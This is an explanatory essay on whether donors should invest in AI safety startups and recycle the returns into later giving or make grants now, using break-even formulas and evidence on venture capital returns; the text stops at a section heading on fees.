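# Investing in AI safety companies to fund later giving, or granting the money now

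## What does it mean to recycle returns into later giving?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Donations fund much of it, and they have grown quickly. Donors gave the field around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026.

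Most funding for AI safety takes the form of grants to people or projects, which give the donor no claim on repayment or profit. But some companies also work on safety, and a donor can buy shares in one of them. If the company does well, the donor sells the shares and either gives the proceeds to safety work or reinvests them for the same purpose. Those proceeds are recycled returns. A donor who turns $100,000 into $300,000 this way can give three times as much, but years later, when each dollar may do more good than it would today or much less.

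The phrase "safety company" covers two kinds of business. Some startups sell safety products, such as software that tests or secures other firms' AI systems. Anthropic, by contrast, builds some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Its founders left the rival developer OpenAI partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. A donor who buys shares in such a developer may help speed up the technology that worries them, a risk that is smaller with a firm that sells testing tools.

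Timing matters more in AI safety than in most charity because of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Safety grants may stop helping once it arrives. Some philanthropists instead think the best time to spend will be the months or years around its arrival.

### $100,000 as a grant

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a researcher. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) records a grant of that size to Vanessa Kosoy for work on a mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. EA Funds pools donations from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) records a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for one year of independent alignment research. So $100,000 pays one researcher for a year, perhaps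 somewhat longer if the researcher lives cheaply. Once the money is spent, nobody has to repay the donor.

What a grant leaves behind is harder to value. The researcher may have published something useful, learned enough to get hired elsewhere, or started an organisation that other funders go on to support. The fund behind both of these grants has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. EA Funds has since closed it and opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants are typically below $150,000. It warns donors that most of these grants will return little or nothing, and that a few large successes have to make up for the rest.

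### $100,000 as startup equity

Equity is a share of ownership in a company. It turns into money only if the holder can sell it or the company pays something out. Young companies sell equity in rounds, starting with a seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. The price usually rises with each round if the business is going well.

*VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives figures for software companies that keep their share registers with Carta, Walker's employer. The median seed round raised $4.1 million at a valuation of $24.3 million, so $100,000 buys about 0.41% of the company.

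That percentage then shrinks when the company issues new shares, which is called dilution. If a company with 1,000 shares issues 220 more to raise money, an investor with ten shares still has ten, but their stake falls from 1% to 0.82%. The investor loses no money as long as the new investors pay a high enough price, because a smaller stake in a more valuable company can be worth more than the original. Walker's median company gave up 18% to new investors in a seed round, 18% in a Series A and 12% in a Series B.

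Some investors invest earlier and at lower prices. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which backs young companies that build tools for AI safety and security. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund puts $100,000 into each company through a "simple agreement for future equity" with a $10 million cap. Under this agreement, the investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells stock at a set price. The cap is the highest valuation at which the money converts, so $100,000 becomes roughly 1% of the company, though the exact figure depends on how the contract counts other shares. The next round then dilutes that stake along with everyone else's.

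The table shows the stakes and their values, calculated from these numbers, for a company that raises all three rounds at Walker's median prices.

| Round | Company valuation | $100,000 invested in the seed round | $100,000 invested earlier, on the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $24.3 million | 0.41%, worth $100,000 | 0.82%, worth $199,000 |
| Series A | $80 million | 0.34%, worth $270,000 | 0.67%, worth $538,000 |
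| Series B | $191 million | 0.30%, worth $567,000 | 0.59%, worth $1.13 million |

These figures are higher than what an average startup returns. Walker's sample contains only companies that had just raised money, so it leaves out startups that ran out of cash before their Series A. The medians for each round also come from different companies, so the table describes a hypothetical firm that succeeds three times in a row.

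The price of investing in a startup has also been rising. The median company was worth $24 million after its seed round in the last quarter of 2025, up from $18 million a year earlier and $16 million the year before that (Dowd 2026, *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*). Over those two years, the stake that $100,000 buys fell by a third, from 0.63% to 0.42%. AI startups cost slightly more than the rest, with a median of $25 million (Walker 2026, *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B*).

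None of the values in the table is cash. To give anything away, the investor needs an exit, an event that turns private shares into cash or publicly traded stock. Usually another company buys the startup, or the startup lists on a stock market. After a listing there is often a lock-up, a period when existing holders can't sell, so a donor may have to wait some months more even after a successful exit.

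Investors describe the result as a multiple, the cash they received divided by the cash they put in. If a buyer pays $191 million for the company after its Series B, the seed investor gets about $567,000, a multiple of 5.7x. If the price is $34 million, the investor gets the original $100,000 back, or 1x. At lower prices the investor loses money, and if the company closes, the investor usually gets nothing. When the sale price is low, the seed investor tends to receive less than these figures, because later investors often have the right to take their own money out first.

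If the exit goes well, the donor has $567,000 but still has to find a researcher or organisation to give it to. Most of those grants will achieve little or nothing, as is true of grants made today. A donor who recycles returns therefore takes the risk that the investment fails, and then the risk that the grants do.

In the meantime, the startup has spent the donor's $100,000 on staff, and if its product makes AI systems safer, that benefit comes on top of any financial return. How much credit the donor can take depends on whether someone else would have provided the money. The same is true of grants. 80,000 Hours argues that good projects often go unnoticed, and that a second funder may arrive after the founder has given up and taken another job, but it adds that other funders sometimes had good reasons for passing over a proposal.

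### Where the money waits

A donor who plans to give later can hold the investment in their own name, which leaves them free to change their mind, or put it into a donor-advised fund. This is a charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction when they contribute and pays out grants later on the donor's advice. The donor cannot take the money back, so it will go to charity, though not necessarily to AI safety.

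Wealthier donors sometimes set up a private foundation, a US charity that usually gets its money from one person or family and has to follow rules on how much it pays out and how it invests. A foundation can make program-related investments, which are investments made mainly for a charitable purpose. These count towards its required payout under US law, so a foundation could in principle buy shares in a safety startup out of its giving budget.

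### Waiting without a startup

Besides granting the money now or investing it in a startup, a donor can put it in liquid investments and give it away later. People who debate this choice often leave out this third option. Liquid investments are assets that the donor can sell on any trading day, such as an index fund or shares in a listed company.

This option matters because it separates the decision of when to give from the decision of what to own until then, which buying a startup stake combines. Someone may have excellent reasons to wait five years, but those reasons do not favour a seed-stage company over a fund that tracks the stock market. Believing that AI will make investors rich is not enough to favour the startup either, since anyone can buy shares in Nvidia or Alphabet, Google's parent company.

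The startup's return should also be compared with that of liquid investments. At an assumed return of 7% a year, $100,000 grows to about $161,000 in seven years. To match that, the company in the table would have to sell for about $54 million after seven years, compared with $34 million to return the original stake. Someone holding listed shares can also sell them within a week, at the market price, if an unusually good grant comes up in the second year or transformative AI starts to look much closer, whereas a seed investor usually cannot.

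A startup can multiply in value in a way that a broad index will not, and investing in one may support safety work directly. A donor has to judge whether these advantages are worth the long wait and the higher chance of losing everything.

### The main positions

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, is the best-known defender of recycling. He was an early backer of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that prominent AI founders can easily raise money, so his staying out would not stop them. He also gives more when he is richer, and he thinks the world needs his giving more if AI advances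 quickly, which is presumably also when AI shares do best.

When another participant in the discussion asked Tallinn whether he had managed to take any profits out of Anthropic, he replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy and that the policy "does not work too well" if transformative AI comes very soon. He also accepted as fair the criticism that someone who fears AI should not invest in it. Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly to keep a financial stake from biasing what he thought and said about the company.

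Tallinn has had a second motive for investing, which is easy to confuse with recycling. He told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care", meaning that he would hold shares that less worried investors would otherwise hold and use them to steer the companies. By then he thought this plan had failed. Recycling does not depend on influence, because a shareholder without any can still sell the shares and give away the money.

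Other donors want to grant early because they think money given now shapes the field and creates organisations that can use larger sums later. EA Funds makes this argument for its small grants, and says that whether a pilot project runs often depends on getting a first $25,000. Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away 50%, wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that he was thinking of drawing on his savings to give more, because he expected Anthropic's employees to bring a lot of new money into the causes he supports.

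The third group would save, and spend heavily around the arrival of transformative AI. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, argue for this in the organisation's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. They think a philanthropist could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money, because markets do not seem to have priced in what is coming. They also think AI workers would then let charities grow without having to hire people, which is slow. Their argument supports owning AI-related assets in general, so a donor can act on it without investing in a startup.

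In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, a charitable funding platform, Carol N (2026) writes that a Forethought draft put a large donor's giving before the end of 2029 at perhaps 5% of their philanthropic budget. Her own figure is 30% to 50%. She argues that other future donors also own AI shares, so a fortune that grows tenfold may still become a smaller fraction of the total money available. She also argues that new organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust.

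An older essay, *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, advised donors to invest first if AI seemed likely to improve gradually. A reader objected that this assumes they could later spend the larger sum well enough to make up for the opportunities they had passed over. MacAskill has a similar worry about his own proposal, since philanthropy may improve only through years of real-world trial and error that no amount of AI labour could shorten. Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, who on this scale surely include anyone with $100,000 to give.

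## How large must a return be to beat a grant made today?

Tallinn, MacAskill and Carol N disagree about what AI will do and when, but they are all making the same comparison, and it fits on one line. Let the good that a dollar does as a grant today equal 1. Buying shares with that dollar does more good if

d + E[m × g × v] > 1

- d is the good the company does with the dollar that would not otherwise have happened, in the same units as the grant.
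- m is the multiple, after fees and tax.
- g is the share of the proceeds that goes to AI safety work.
- v is the relative value of a later dollar, meaning the good a dollar does when the donor finally gives it, divided by the good it would do today.

E stands for expected value, the average of all outcomes the donor thinks possible, weighted by their probability. One invested dollar becomes m dollars. Of these, m × g reach safety work, and each does v times as much good as a dollar today. If m, g and v were known in advance, the break-even multiple would be (1 − d) ÷ (g × v).

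Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, uses a similar formula in *Investing to give*. The formula multiplies the financial return by the chance that the money still goes to good causes and by the change in what a dollar can achieve. It has no d because Founders Pledge assumes that the donor holds index funds while waiting.

### A seven-year wait

Suppose the investment returns 2.5x after seven years, which is about 14% a year, and 80% of the proceeds go to safety work. Each dollar invested then yields two dollars of later grants.

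If v falls 20% a year, a dollar in year seven does only 0.21 as much good as a dollar today, and the later grants are worth 0.42. Investing then does more good only if d exceeds 0.58, meaning the company does more than 58% as much good with the money as a grant today would. If v falls 5% a year, v is still 0.70 in year seven, the later grants are worth 1.40, and investing does more good even if the company does nothing for safety. With no safety benefit from the company, the two choices are equal when v falls about 9.4% a year.

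| Yearly change in v | v after seven years | Worth of later grants at 2.5x | Break-even multiple if d = 0 | Break-even multiple if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 5% | 1.41 | 2.81 | 0.9x | 0.6x |
| No change | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.3x | 0.9x |
| Falls 5% | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| Falls 10% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2.6x | 1.8x |
| Falls 20% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 6.0x | 4.2x |

A longer delay makes the later grants worth less when v is falling. If the same 2.5x return takes ten years, the grants are worth 1.20 instead of 1.40 at a 5% decline, and 0.70 instead of 0.96 at a 10% decline.

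Some of the decline in v may come from the risk that transformative AI arrives before the money is granted and safety grants stop helping. If that risk is 10% a year, it alone lowers v by 10% a year. New donors lower v further, while better knowledge of which projects work raises it.

*Giving now vs. later* (Christiano, 2013) states the rule in yearly rates and says that a donor should give now only if the good done per dollar is falling faster than the gap between market returns and economic growth. Christiano subtracts growth because the benefits of an early gift also compound, at roughly the rate the economy grows. He was writing about aid to poor countries, and safety research less clearly compounds this way. To the extent that it does, v has to reflect it, since other researchers have seven more years to build on a result published today.

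### The good the company does

For d to be large, the company has to do some good, and the donor's money has to change how much good it does. Founders Pledge's *Impact investing report* (2018) calls the second condition additionality and points out that ordinary investors can ignore it, because their profit is the same even if someone else would have earned it otherwise. A donor has to consider it, because if another investor would have bought the same shares at the same price, the company ends up with the same money either way, and d is close to zero however useful the product is.

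*EA-Aligned Impact Investing* (Wong and Roderick, 2021) describes an estimate of d for Mind Ease, an anti-anxiety app. The Total Portfolio Project, which studies investing for altruistic ends, did the analysis for someone considering the company's seed round. It gave Mind Ease a 25% chance of success and, allowing for the risk of failure, expected the app to add about 22,000 years of healthy life. It estimated that a lead investment of $500,000 would raise the company's chance of getting funded by 15 percentage points, so it credited the investor with about 3,300 of those years. The most effective health charities could achieve roughly the same for $150,000. A dollar invested would therefore do about as much good as 30 cents donated, not counting any financial return, so d was 0.3.

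Paying for the whole $1.5 million round would have raised the chance of funding by only 20 percentage points, and d would have been 0.13. The investor chose to lead the round instead, which costs less per unit of influence because other investors supply the rest of the money.

These estimates depend heavily on uncertain inputs. Two reviewers put the benefit per user at 0.25 and 0.01 healthy years, and the analysis used 0.02. d would have been 3.75 with the higher figure and 0.15 with the lower one. The 15 points drew on Kerr, Lerner and Schoar's 2013 study of two groups of angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. That study found a 16-point effect on funding, but the effect was not statistically significant. An estimate for an AI safety startup would be even rougher, because the field has no agreed unit like a year of healthy life.

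Higher values of d also tend to come with lower values of m. A startup that promises a market return will probably find other investors, which lowers d, and a startup that nobody else will fund probably has a lower expected return. Founders Pledge thinks investing for impact is likely to be the best choice only in particular circumstances, such as when the donor invests early in a neglected area, accepts a financial sacrifice and knows more than other investors. A security engineer who understands a product that most venture capitalists don't might qualify, but someone who gets a small place in a popular round does not.

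d can be negative too. If a donor thinks that investing in an AI developer does harm equal to half the good of a grant, the later grants must be worth more than 1.5 to make up for it, and even the 5% case above falls short.

### Multiplying the averages

The E in the condition applies to the whole product, so a donor who estimates m and v separately and multiplies the averages can get the answer badly wrong.

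Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and all the proceeds go to safety. In the first, AI companies boom and the startup returns 5x, but so much money has reached AI safety that another dollar does only 0.2 times as much good as it would today (v = 0.2). In the second, the startup fails, and a dollar still does as much good as it does now (v = 1). The investor's later grants are worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 in the first world and nothing in the second, so investing has an expected value of 0.5, half that of a grant made today. Multiplying the average return of 2.5 by the average v of 0.6 gives 1.5, which wrongly favours investing because it ignores that the investor has money only in the world where a dollar does less good.

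The covariance of m and v, which measures how much they move together, is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. *When to diversify?*, a forum post that draws on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shows how to treat covariance as part of the return. Dividing the covariance by the average v gives −1.67, and adding that to the multiple reduces it from 2.5x to 0.83x. The risky startup is therefore worth the same to this donor as an investment certain to lose 17% of its value.

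If v is instead 1 in the boom and 0.2 when the startup fails, the averages are the same as before but the expected value is 2.5. Tallinn thinks the world needs his giving more when AI advances quickly, which would mean that m and v rise together in this way. Roth Tran (2015), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, worked out the general case for charitable endowments. In her model, a foundation can do more good by holding extra shares in the companies it opposes if those companies prosper when its work is most needed. For example, a charity that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares. Roth Tran calls this mission hedging.

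For an investment with a lower average return to do more good, money may have to be much more useful in the cases where that investment does well. In a climate example from *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. If both outcomes are equally likely, the shares earn $35,000 on average, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000. If the diversified portfolio earns the same in both cases, the fossil fuel shares do more good only if a dollar is more than four times as useful under severe warming as under mild warming.

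For AI safety, nobody knows whether the correlation between investment returns and the cost-effectiveness of giving is positive or negative. *When to diversify?* describes two hypothetical donors. One expects giving to become more cost-effective when AI progresses quickly, and so gains from owning AI shares, though the post assumes a correlation of only 30%. The other invests in a risky company that already makes up 30% of all the wealth meant for effective altruist giving, and loses because many other donors also have money to give whenever the company does well. Anthropic shares could fit both descriptions. The post's tentative view is that the penalty for owning what other donors own is the bigger effect, but it says a donor devoted to one narrow cause may have reason to make a concentrated bet. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* finds that effective altruist donors,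 given what they own now, would gain more at the margin from better risk-adjusted returns than from seeking mission-correlated investments. Correlation is probably less of an issue for a single seed-stage startup than for a leading AI developer, because young companies so often fail for reasons specific to them.

Uncertainty about v can favour waiting even without any correlation. If a later dollar is equally likely to be twice or half as useful, v averages 1.25. A similar effect drives the results in *Investing to give*, which models a donor who holds index funds for ten years and then gives to whatever most improves the long-term future, not necessarily AI safety. Investing has a 70% chance of beating giving now but does nine times as much good on average, with a 90% range from 0.1 to nearly 40 times. Many of the experts surveyed saw a meaningful chance that new knowledge would make giving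 more than ten times as cost-effective, which raises the average. Founders Pledge warns that the experts did not all agree and that its survey had important limitations. The ninefold average probably applies poorly to AI safety, where lessons learned after transformative AI may come too late to use.

### Startup or index fund

A startup has to beat an index fund, which returns about 1.6x over seven years at 7% a year. *The case for investing to give later* (2020) puts the average return after inflation at about 7% a year for large US companies since 1926 and about 5% for shares worldwide since 1900. At 5%, the fund would return 1.4x. Investors normally quote startup multiples without adjusting for inflation, so if the fund earns 7% on top of 2.5% inflation, the startup has to return 1.9x to match it.

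Since g and v depend mostly on the donor and the date, they are roughly the same for both investments. Buying an index fund also does little or nothing for safety, so, leaving correlation aside, the startup beats the fund if d + (m − 1.6) × g × v is greater than zero. At a 5% decline in v, with 80% of proceeds going to safety, the fund is worth 0.90, the grant 1 and the 2.5x startup 1.40. A startup that returned 1.5x would be worth 0.84, so it would need a d above 0.06 to beat the fund and above 0.16 to beat the grant.

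At a 20% decline, the fund is worth only 0.27. A donor who expects that decline should grant the money now, unless a startup with a high d is available.

This comparison undervalues the fund because it assumes the donor holds it for the full seven years. The donor can sell early to pay for an unusually good grant, a strategy Founders Pledge calls "watch then pounce". Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a grant three times as good as today's appears in two years. By then the fund has grown to 1.14 times its starting value, and the option to spend it on that grant raises its worth from 0.90 to 1.36. That is close to the startup's 1.40, and the donor probably couldn't sell the startup stake in time to fund such a grant.

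### Investing the proceeds again

Some investors plan to reinvest their money more than once. The directory *Founder Toolkit* lists Metaplanet, Tallinn's investment firm, as an "evergreen" fund, which keeps operating and reinvesting instead of closing after a set number of years. Its profits go to AI safety non-profits. The directory also lists the Astera Foundation, which makes grants and also invests in companies to earn returns for such non-profits.

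If f is the expected value of m × g × v in one round, a donor who invests once and then grants the proceeds does d + f of good. A donor who reinvests the proceeds in a similar company, and grants only after the second exit, does d + f × d + f × f, if all the quantities stay the same. Reinvesting is better exactly when d + f is greater than 1, which is also the condition for a single investment to beat a grant today. With d = 0.3 and f = 1.40, one round is worth 1.70 and two are worth 2.68. With the same d and f = 0.42, one round is worth 0.72 and two are worth 0.60.

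Reinvesting therefore widens the gap between the investment and a grant, so an investment that loses to a grant in its first round falls further behind. It also delays giving, since someone who invests in 2026 and again in 2033 gives the money away in 2040. A steady 5% decline in v is a less safe assumption over those fourteen years than over seven.

Foundations can accept much lower returns if the investment itself does enough good. Bridgespan's *Beyond the Grant* notes that program-related investments typically return less than the market, and that foundations use the proceeds for further grants or investments. Suppose that after seven years, when v is 0.70, a foundation gets back only what it invested and spends all of it on safety. The investment beats a grant if d is above 0.30, which is about what the Total Portfolio Project estimated for Mind Ease's lead investor.

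### Grants that bring in money

A grant can raise further money too. Founders Pledge (2025) reports that each $1 spent on its work in 2024 led to $26 in donations, of which $16 went to charities it recommends. At face value, that is a 16x return without investing in shares, but some of those donors would have given anyway. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared estimates of this effect from 22 groups that encourage effective giving. Among groups with broadly similar surveys, it attributed about 60% of the variation to differences in method.

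Early support can also help a new organisation attract larger funders. Halcyon Futures makes grants and helps founders start organisations to address risks from advanced AI. Its founder claims, in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, that it helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years, and helped them raise over $300 million in follow-on funding. It is hard to say how much of that money would otherwise have gone to other safety work. Sometimes the later money is commercial. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, both began as non-profits and later spun off companies, according to Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*. A grant to such a non-profit does not entitle the donor to shares in the spun-off company.

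Founders Pledge left grants of this kind out of its ninefold estimate and thinks they could match or beat financial investment. They belong on the grant's side of the break-even condition, because the 1 should stand for the best grant available, including any money it attracts. Suppose a donor finds a fundraising project that does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as an ordinary safety grant. If similar projects will still need money in seven years, both sides rise by the same factor, and the startup in the 5% case is still worth 1.40 times as much as the grant made today. If only ordinary grants are left by then, the startup is worth 0.93 times as much, and the donor should fund the project now.

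## What does early-stage startup equity return on average?

The seven-year example assumed that a startup returns 2.5x, which is near the top of the range of past averages (about 2x to 2.6x before fund fees). Most individual investments did far worse. In each of the large samples below, about half or more made no profit.

The most complete evidence comes from Norway, where companies report every purchase and sale of their shares to the tax authorities. *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to follow 76,338 angel investors in companies founded between 2004 and 2017. It counts as an angel any non-founder who put at least 10,000 kroner (about $1,700) into a private company's financing round. By the end of 2018, 45,180 investments had ended at least in part, through a sale or a liquidation. More than a third of these were total losses,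 and the median investment returned 0.32 times the money invested. The mean was 2.38 times, because the best 1% returned more than 50 times.

Tax records capture the failures that surveys tend to miss, but the companies in these records were mostly small Norwegian businesses. The median angel investor put in about $8,000 in the year the company was founded and received around 30% of the company, whereas $100,000 in a median American seed round now buys 0.41%.

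Figures for venture capital, meaning funds that pool investors' money to buy stakes in young companies, come mainly from the industry itself. Levine, a venture investor, reported in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (2014) that the investment firm Correlation Ventures had examined over 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that 65% returned less than investors put in, while 4% returned 10x or more. A company that raised four rounds counts as four financings. Levine calculated that a fund with 20 average investments would return about 2.06x before fees. He reported in a 2019 follow-up, *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, that the results had barely changed when Correlation Ventures repeated the analysis.

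Evans's *In praise of failure* reports on just over 7,000 investments by venture funds, using data that Horsley Bridge, an investor in those funds, shared with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. About half of the investments lost money, while the 6% that returned at least 10x produced 60% of all returns.

In the best-known study of angel investors, Robert Wiltbank and Warren Boeker surveyed members of organised investment groups in 2007. The members' average return was 2.6x after three and a half years, according to a summary by patsko (2007). This is probably higher than the average for all angels, since people who join such groups tend to be more experienced, and investors who did well may be more willing to answer a survey.

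| Source | Investments | Share that lost money | Share returning 10x or more | Mean before fund fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsen and colleagues | 45,180 by Norwegian angels | About 75%, including those that broke even | Under 5% | 2.4x |
| Correlation Ventures, in Levine | Over 21,000 venture financings | 65% | 4% | About 2.1x |
| Horsley Bridge, in Evans | Over 7,000 by venture funds | About 50% | 6% | Not given |
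| Wiltbank and Boeker, in patsko | Exits by members of angel groups | 52% | 7% | 2.6x |

None of these samples isolates AI safety startups, which are too new to have a comparable record.

### Why the average is so much higher than the typical result

Startups can be a good investment on average even if most of them fail, because an investor can't lose more than they put in and their possible gains have no such limit. If nine equal investments return nothing and the tenth returns 30x, the average return is 3x. People often confuse the typical outcome with the expected value when they infer poor average returns from the failure rate.

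For most donors, the average return matters more than the risk of loss. $100,000 is a tiny part of what donors spend on AI safety each year, so a donor's 300,000th dollar does nearly as much good as their first. A one-in-ten chance of giving $1 million is therefore worth about as much as giving $100,000 for certain, if the grants happen at the same time. Someone saving for retirement would be foolish to take the same bet, because it carries a large chance of ruin.

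The table below turns the Norwegian results into a simple distribution. The shares and ranges follow the published percentiles. The averages within each range are assumptions, except the last, which is set so that the overall mean matches the published 2.38x.

| Share of investments | Range of returns | Average within the range | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Nothing | 0x | 0 |
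| 40% | Up to 1x | 0.5x | 0.20 |
| 15% | 1x to 3.3x | 2x | 0.30 |
| 5% | 3.3x to 8.4x | 5x | 0.25 |
| 4% | 8.4x to 51x | 20x | 0.80 |
| 1% | Over 51x | 83x | 0.83 |

Suppose a donor splits their money equally between 20 companies that succeed or fail independently. There is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none of them is in the top 1%, in which case the expected return is 1.57x, about what an index fund earns in seven years at 7%. There is a 36% chance that none is in the top 5%, which gives an expected return of 0.79x, and a 30% chance that exactly one is in the 20x group and none is in the top 1%, which gives about 1.75x. In the remaining third of cases, the portfolio returns 4.6x on average, which raises the overall mean to 2.38x.

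The result depends heavily on the best companies' returns. Suppose instead that 65% of companies return 0.2x, 24% return 1.5x, 10% return 5x and 1% return 50x. The mean is then 1.49x, and a portfolio with no 50x company returns, on average, only what it cost. These assumptions are more pessimistic than the Correlation Ventures data support, since 4% of financings in that data returned 10x or more, compared with 1% here.

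Buying more companies of the same average quality makes the result more predictable without changing the expected return. The donor would need 69 companies to have a 50% chance of including one from the top 1%. Splitting $100,000 that way would put about $1,450 into each, an amount few startups would accept directly.

Spreading money across startups matters less if many donors each back one or two different companies, because their gains and losses partly cancel out across the field. But AI safety startups may sell to the same customers, compete with the same large developers and depend on the same regulations, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. *Beyond Picking Winners* (Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) modelled venture portfolios in which companies with similar founders, locations and markets tend to do the same. This correlation leaves the expected number of successes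 unchanged, but makes very good results more common and moderate ones rarer. The chance that a portfolio of 20 similar startups contains no big winner is therefore probably higher than 82%.

### How extreme the winners are

AngelList, a platform that lets people invest together in startups, studied the upper end of returns more closely in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020). Of the 1,808 investments it examined, all made before the Series C round, the profitable ones fit a power law, a distribution in which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. The shape parameter α was about 2.3, so the chance of a return above x is proportional to x^−1.3. Making x ten times larger therefore makes a return above it about 20 times rarer.

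It also means that returns between 100x and 1,000x add half as much to the average as returns between 10x and 100x. Each further tenfold step adds half as much as the one before, so the average is finite. If α were 2 or lower, each step would add at least as much as the one before, and the average would have no upper limit. Kauffman Fellows' *Venture returns with Abe Othman of AngelList* discusses evidence that α is 2 or lower for seed investments. No real company can grow without limit, but the finding suggests that even thousands of past deals may be too few to measure the average reliably.

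Othman simulated 50,000 investors who each picked ten of the 1,808 deals at random. Before fees, 66% of them did worse than someone who invested in every deal, and after fees 74% did. The expected return before fees was the same either way, but most of the investors who did worse had missed the few best companies. The returns are based largely on share prices from each company's latest financing round, and many of the companies had not yet paid their investors anything.

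### Finding better companies

An investor in only a few startups must hope to choose well or buy cheaply. CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), by the economist and investor Scott Shane, argues that investors should concentrate on price and on avoiding obvious failures. In his example of 100 equal investments, 60 return nothing, 25 return 1.8x, ten return 5x, four return 18x and one returns 50x. The average is 2.17x, though the article gives 2.6x. Making the 50x result 10% more likely adds only 0.05x, whereas paying less raises the return on every company that succeeds.

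The Norwegian evidence suggests that finding winners matters more. Karlsen and colleagues used angels' experience, connections and other characteristics to predict who would do best. The top third were 1.9 percentage points more likely than the bottom third to land an investment in the best 5%, a large difference when the average chance is 5%. They were no better at avoiding losses. Angels who sat on the company's board or already knew its founder also tended to earn more. A donor with years in AI security might have a similar advantage, but it would be hard to prove from the handful of investments most people make.

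Shane's point about price is a reason for caution about old averages, because seed valuations have risen recently and a given sum now buys a stake a third smaller. If companies still sold for the same amounts as in the Correlation Ventures data, the smaller stake alone would reduce Levine's 2.06x to 1.37x. Companies may now sell for more, especially in AI, but investors who buy at today's prices need that to happen to match the old return.

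### Returns that nobody observes

Estimates can also go wrong because investors learn what a private company is worth only when it raises money, is bought or goes public. Successful companies do these things more often, while a struggling one may go years without a new price. Averaging the available prices therefore exaggerates returns.

*The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) estimated the size of this error by modelling both how a company's value grows and how likely that value is to be observed. Accounting for the companies whose values were not observed cut the average return from 698% a year to 59%. A typical company earned far less than 59%. The average logarithmic return, which is closer to the typical result, was 15% a year.

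A later study, *Risk and return characteristics of venture capital-backed entrepreneurial companies* (2011), used a more general correction for the problem and found lower risk-adjusted returns than earlier work had. *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023) used machine learning to fill in missing valuations between 2010 and 2022, and estimated the expected return at about 38% a year.

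At 38% a year, an investment would return 9.5x in seven years, several times what investors in the cash-based studies received. Such yearly figures are a poor guide to long-term returns because they depend on estimated values instead of cash, both Cochrane's data and the newer sample include a boom, and startups tend to grow more slowly as they age. The studies that compare money paid in with money paid out are a better basis for a donor's estimate of m.

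### Venture funds and the stock market

*Private equity performance*, by Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, compares nearly 1,400 American buyout and venture funds with listed shares. The venture funds beat listed shares in the 1990s but fell behind them in the 2000s. *How Do Private Equity Investments Perform Compared to Public Equity?*, by the same economists, found the same pattern in a sample of more than 1,800 North American funds. The decade in which a donor invests may therefore matter as much as whether they choose startups or listed shares.

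Shane claims that about 90% of early-stage venture investors do worse after fees than a fund that tracks the Nasdaq, but he doesn't say in his article which data this comes from. Even if he is right, the average dollar in venture capital could have kept up with the Nasdaq if the top 10% did well enough. In the Horsley Bridge data, among investments that returned more than 10x, good funds averaged around 20x and the best funds almost 70x, according to a16z's *Performance data and the Babe Ruth effect in venture capital*. The best funds also lost money on more of their deals than good ones did.

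Much of the return on recently raised funds is still on paper. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2025) reports that funds raised record sums in the early 2020s, and that startup listings and sales then largely stopped. By the second quarter of 2025, fund managers were under pressure to pay cash back to their investors.

### What fees take

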